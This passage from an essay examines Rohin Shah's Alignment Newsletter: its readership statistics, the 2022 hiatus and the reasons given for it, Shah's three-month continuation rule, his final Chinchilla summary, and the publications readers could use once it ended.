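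In April, Shah had stressed his firmer opinions when explaining why he left things out. In AN #149 he wrote that he had become excited about many more subfields than he could follow, so he relied on quick judgements about which papers would be exciting, and many good and relevant articles never got a summary. He still tried to cover almost every good new paper or post that was directly about alignment. His personal taste mattered most for the much larger body of work that was only relevant to it.

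He also said that his summaries contained things the authors would agree with, but that he usually removed claims he thought were wrong, unless they were central to the article. He added that authors often had a chance to comment before publication and were usually happy with the result. Removing claims probably made the summaries more reliable guides to the subject, but it made them less reliable guides to the papers, because readers could not see which mistakes Shah had taken out. This was another good reason to take his warning about evaluation seriously.

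### More readers, the same number of clicks

The newsletter's audience had grown a lot by April 2021, although a smaller share of subscribers opened each issue or followed a link. The numbers of people in this table are the rates multiplied by the number of subscribers.

| | April 2019 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
| Open rate | just over 50% | about 39% |
| People opening an issue | about 450 | about 950 |
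| Click-through rate | 10–15% | about 4% |
| People following a link | 89–133 | about 98 |

The list gained about 15 subscribers a week over the two years without any push for publicity, nearly twice as many as in an ordinary week of the first year. Growth slowed after that. According to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* page, the list had over 2,600 subscribers in May 2022. If the figure was close to 2,600, the list had grown by only about three people a week since the retrospective.

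Shah wasn't too worried about the falling rates. He expected some people to lose interest over time and to ignore or filter the emails without unsubscribing. He had discounted this effect in 2019, but two more years gave people much more time to stop reading.

He also guessed that publicity would have raised the open rate by bringing in new subscribers, who are probably more likely to open an email. But the list already had many new subscribers, since at least 1,554 of the 2,443 (64%) had joined since the first retrospective. His point still has some merit, because in April 2019 nobody had been on the public list for more than a year. He had suggested then that people who came by word of mouth were keener, but even if they were, the open rate still fell.

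The figures can't show whether old or new subscribers were responsible. The share of newer subscribers opening issues could have been anywhere from about a third, if all of the 450 or so people who opened issues in 2019 still did, to about 60%, if none of them did. The open rate may not have been a very good measure anyway. At the start of the pandemic it alternated between below 20% and above 40%, never in between, and Shah had no idea why. Readers' interest is unlikely to swing like that from issue to issue, so the cause was more likely how the emails were delivered or counted.

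The drop in clicks is more striking. In 2019, between 20% and 30% of the people who opened an issue followed a link, but in 2021 only about 10% did. These figures exclude people who had stopped opening the emails, so they can't explain the drop, though some people may have opened the emails and immediately closed them. Shah's other two explanations fit better. His summaries explained more, so readers had less need to go to the original, and he covered fewer items, so readers were less likely to find one that interested them.

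If the fuller summaries were the main cause, the fall was a sign of success, because Shah wanted people to be able to learn from an entry without opening the paper. But a loss of interest among readers would also have reduced clicks. Shah reported no comparison of clicks on short and long summaries in the same issue, which would have helped separate these explanations.

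## The halt of 2022 and the reasons on record

The newsletter slowed months before it stopped. AN #145, the anniversary issue, came out on 9 April 2021. MyPodcastData's episode list, *Explore every episode of the podcast Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, dates AN #163 to 8 September 2021, so Shah was still publishing almost every week that summer. The next eight issues took 19 weeks. GreaterWrong, an alternative interface for LessWrong, dates AN #171 to 21 January 2022, and no issue followed for more than five months.

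| Issues | Period | Average time per issue |
|---|---|---|
| #146 to #163 | 9 April to 8 September 2021 | 8 days |
| #164 to #171 | 8 September 2021 to 21 January 2022 | 17 days |
| #172 | 21 January to 5 July 2022 | 165 days |
| #173 | 5 to 21 July 2022 | 16 days |

The September date comes from the podcast. Its episodes for the last two issues came out on the same days as the issues, so the date is unlikely to be far off.

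Shah doesn't seem to have told readers in January that he was taking a break. Somebody updated the subscriber count on the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* page that May but left in place the description of weekly summaries and the statement that Shah "continues to run it".

### The return in July

AN #172 appeared on 5 July under the title "Sorry for the long hiatus!". Robert Miles read Shah's short explanation aloud in the Alignment Newsletter Podcast's *Alignment Newsletter #172* (2022). Shah said he had been very busy for the past few months and hadn't found time to write. He was also "a bit tired of writing it" and so lacked motivation. He intended to start again, but didn't think he could commit to a weekly schedule.

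The rest of the issue consisted of 12 notices that he would have run earlier and whose deadlines hadn't passed. Nine were job adverts, and none summarized research. The longest notice was for the Inverse Scaling Prize, which offered $250,000 in total for tasks that language models do worse at as they get larger. Shah thought such tasks would show where training a model to predict the next word fails to produce what people want. Another notice was for a survey about which resources readers used to learn about alignment or keep track of it.

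Readers seem to have been pleased to see the newsletter back. In Shah's LessWrong index, AN #172 has 54 points, more than all but three other issues, though nobody commented on it.

GreaterWrong dates AN #173 to 21 July. It was a normal issue again, with six summaries, two opinions and eight notices. Shah was catching up on a backlog, and led with two DeepMind language models, Gopher and Chinchilla, whose papers had come out in December 2021 and March 2022. Five of the six works he summarised came from DeepMind, where he worked. In 2019 a commenter had proposed that an independent organisation run the newsletter so that readers wouldn't worry about a lab's spin, and this issue would have given such readers some reason to worry.

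The Chinchilla entry is a good example of what the newsletter offered at the end. A developer with a fixed amount of computing power can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. The researchers looked for the best split. They assumed that the ideal number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) grows in proportion to C^a and the ideal amount of data in proportion to C^b, where C is the computing power. Since C is proportional to parameters times data, a + b = 1.

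They estimated the exponents in three ways. In the one Shah liked best, they fixed the budget C, trained models of different sizes, and fitted a parabola to the models' errors. The lowest point of the parabola gave the best size for that budget. Repeating this for other budgets gave a = 0.49, and the other two methods gave 0.50 and 0.46.

Shah rounded both exponents to 0.5. A developer with ten times the computing power should then train a model 3.2 times as large on 3.2 times as much data. An earlier study had put the exponents at 0.74 and 0.26, which would mean a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much data. If the new estimate was right, developers had been building models too big for the amount of text they trained them on. Chinchilla was trained with the same computing power as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data, and it did better on a wide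 range of tests.

In his opinion section, Shah considered what this meant for forecasts of when AI would transform the world. Someone who extrapolates from recent progress should expect it sooner, because developers can get more out of the same computing power. But the bio anchors method starts from the model size needed, and the paper implied that training a model of any given size takes more computing power than people had thought. That pushes the forecast later, unless the required size should also come down, and Shah wasn't sure that it should. He told readers who didn't want the equations to skip to this part.

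No further issue appeared. AN #173 was still the newest episode in MyPodcastData's list in June 2026. In November 2025, the LessWrong index also ended with that issue. Its introduction still called the newsletter "a weekly publication", but Shah's homepage described it as "on indefinite hiatus". He doesn't seem to have written a farewell post.

### Stated reasons and likely causes

Shah attributed the gap before July to a lack of time and motivation. He doesn't seem to have explained why he stopped again two issues later. The same reasons probably still applied, since he had warned that he couldn't promise a regular schedule, but this is an inference.

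His tiredness had probably been building for a long time. By 2019 the newsletter was already taking more extra hours and he was getting less out of the reading, so more of the work was for other people's benefit. He also had little help by the end. The Alignment Newsletter Podcast's notes credit him with the lead summary in seven of the eight issues from AN #164 to AN #171. Dan Hendrycks wrote the other, about one of his own papers.

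His move from Berkeley to DeepMind is a less convincing explanation, because Shah finished his PhD in 2020 and still published almost weekly until September 2021. His later promotion may have mattered more. He was head of AGI alignment and safety by 4 December 2025, when Wiblin recorded the interview that came out the following June. But the EA Forum page described him only as a researcher at DeepMind in May 2022, when no issue had appeared for four months. Leading that work would be a good reason not to restart the newsletter, but it can't explain the lack of issues that spring unless he was already doing much of the job.

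Shah did not name the growth of the field as a reason in 2022, and it is the easiest cause to overstate. He had predicted in 2019 that he wouldn't be able to keep up, and his last two issues contain 16 job adverts, a sign of how quickly the field was expanding. One advert was for 19 or so different roles at Anthropic, and he described three of the organisations hiring as new. But in 2019 he had presented growth as a reason to cover a smaller share of the work, and he did that for two years while the newsletter came out nearly every week. Growth may have made the job more tiring, because there was always more to read and more to leave out.

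He might also have concluded that the newsletter wasn't worth his time. In the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, he wrote that he might one day stop or scale back significantly because its value was so uncertain. His message in AN #172 counts somewhat against this explanation. He apologised for the gap and said he meant to go back to the newsletter, which he would have had little reason to do if he had decided it was no longer worthwhile.

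### The three-month rule

Shah had a rule for stopping the newsletter, but he didn't follow it in 2022. He first promised himself that he would write for at least six months. By April 2019 he had replaced that promise with a rolling commitment to always continue for at least another three months, as long as most other people thought the newsletter was valuable. He could end the commitment at any time, presumably when he no longer thought the newsletter was worth his time. He would then write for three more months while he worked out what should happen to it.

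Shah thought it was generally bad for a project to proceed in "fits and starts", with its quality depending on how motivated its author felt. He also thought it was bad for a project to be at risk of cancellation solely because its creator had stopped valuing it. He wanted to protect readers from both, but admitted that he hadn't argued for either claim and invited readers to ask him about them.

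The rule allowed for some delay, and Shah had been comfortable with short delays in 2019, but a gap of 165 days is much harder to excuse. It was longer than the notice period, and readers got neither the notice nor the three months of further issues. The condition about other people's opinions probably still held, since readers had rated the newsletter highly in the 2021 survey.

Shah is not known to have withdrawn the rule before 2022. He may have dropped it privately or stopped thinking about it, since he had called the original promise an internal one. He came close to withdrawing it in AN #172, when he said he couldn't commit to a weekly schedule, which gave readers less reason to expect regular issues. But he also told them he intended to resume, so they had no reason to expect only one more issue.

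The rule's three months of notice began when Shah decided to stop, and in 2022 he may never have made that decision. A busy author can plan to write next week and keep putting it off for five months. This weakness probably mattered more than whether the rule was formally in force. A limit on the gap between issues, after which he had to write one or announce a pause, would have dealt with this better.

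It would also have given him a chance to hand the newsletter over. In September 2019, CHAI reported that the newsletter had standardised its processes and norms and had a formal application process for new writers. By 2021, however, most of the recruits had stopped writing, and Shah was choosing papers partly by how well they fitted his own understanding of alignment. A successor could have taken over the spreadsheet and the script, but would have had to judge for themselves what mattered.

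By Shah's own standard, he stopped for a poor reason. In 2019 he had distinguished "good" reasons for failing, such as nobody wanting to read a newsletter about alignment, from "bad" ones, such as the author losing motivation. He had worried that an early failure would put readers off later newsletters. That was much less of a concern after 173 issues, because anyone starting a new alignment newsletter in 2022 could see that more than 2,600 people had signed up for the last one. His objection to publishing in fits and starts still applied, and the return in July made the problem worse because it left subscribers with a second silence to interpret.

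Shah later argued against a different kind of commitment, firm public promises about safety by AI companies. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that research changes what the best action is, so he opposed "tying yourself to the mast". Two or three years earlier, for example, people had favoured putting more alignment research into the text that models learn from, but he said most would now want to filter it out. He also thought such promises don't work, because a company can get out of one if it wants to.

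Shah was talking about companies, and his rule for the newsletter was much less demanding. It committed him to three months at a time and specified how he could stop. The halt still fits his second argument quite well, because announcing the rule in 2019 did not make him keep it three years later.

### What readers could use instead

In 2019 one reader told Shah that they relied on the newsletter to find new work. Another valued the summaries and opinions and found the section on general progress in AI very helpful. When the newsletter stopped in July 2022, readers like these lost all of this at once and had to look for replacements in different places.

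At least one new publication followed three months after AN #173. On 22 October 2022, a post on LessWrong and the EA Forum announced *The ML Safety Updates* as a "Newsletter for Alignment Research" and linked to Shah's one-year retrospective.

Readers who mainly wanted opinions could turn to older newsletters such as Import AI and ChinAI, which covers AI in China. Shah had credited part of their success to how much opinion they contained. Neither is mainly about alignment, so readers couldn't rely on them to assess a new alignment paper.

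Shah later praised AI Lab Watch, an independent scorecard that rates AI companies on how well they guard against existential or other severe catastrophic risks. Zach Stein-Perlman ran it alone, spending about half his working time on it by Shah's guess. He read companies' governance documents closely enough to base conclusions on individual sentences. Shah told 80,000 Hours that it was his favourite scorecard, though he wasn't sure it was serving a useful function yet. He said work like this would be one of his top two choices if he had to change careers. He evidently still saw value in one careful person reading a great deal and telling others what to make of it. But the scorecard judges companies, so it doesn't tell researchers which papers to read.

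In 2019, a commenter had asked for a quarterly or yearly summary of the most important papers. Shah replied that readers could pick the most interesting papers from the yearly review of the alignment literature and look up his summaries of them in the spreadsheet. He said this would also show them someone else's view of what was important, and might turn up work on agent foundations that he had missed. He was thinking of writing a similar overview every 25 issues, partly to see whether his opinions had changed.

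That method still works for research from 2018 to mid-2022, and the LessWrong index still linked to the spreadsheet in November 2025. Shah's last issue came out four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. For later research, readers can find papers through a literature review, but they don't have his summaries or opinions.
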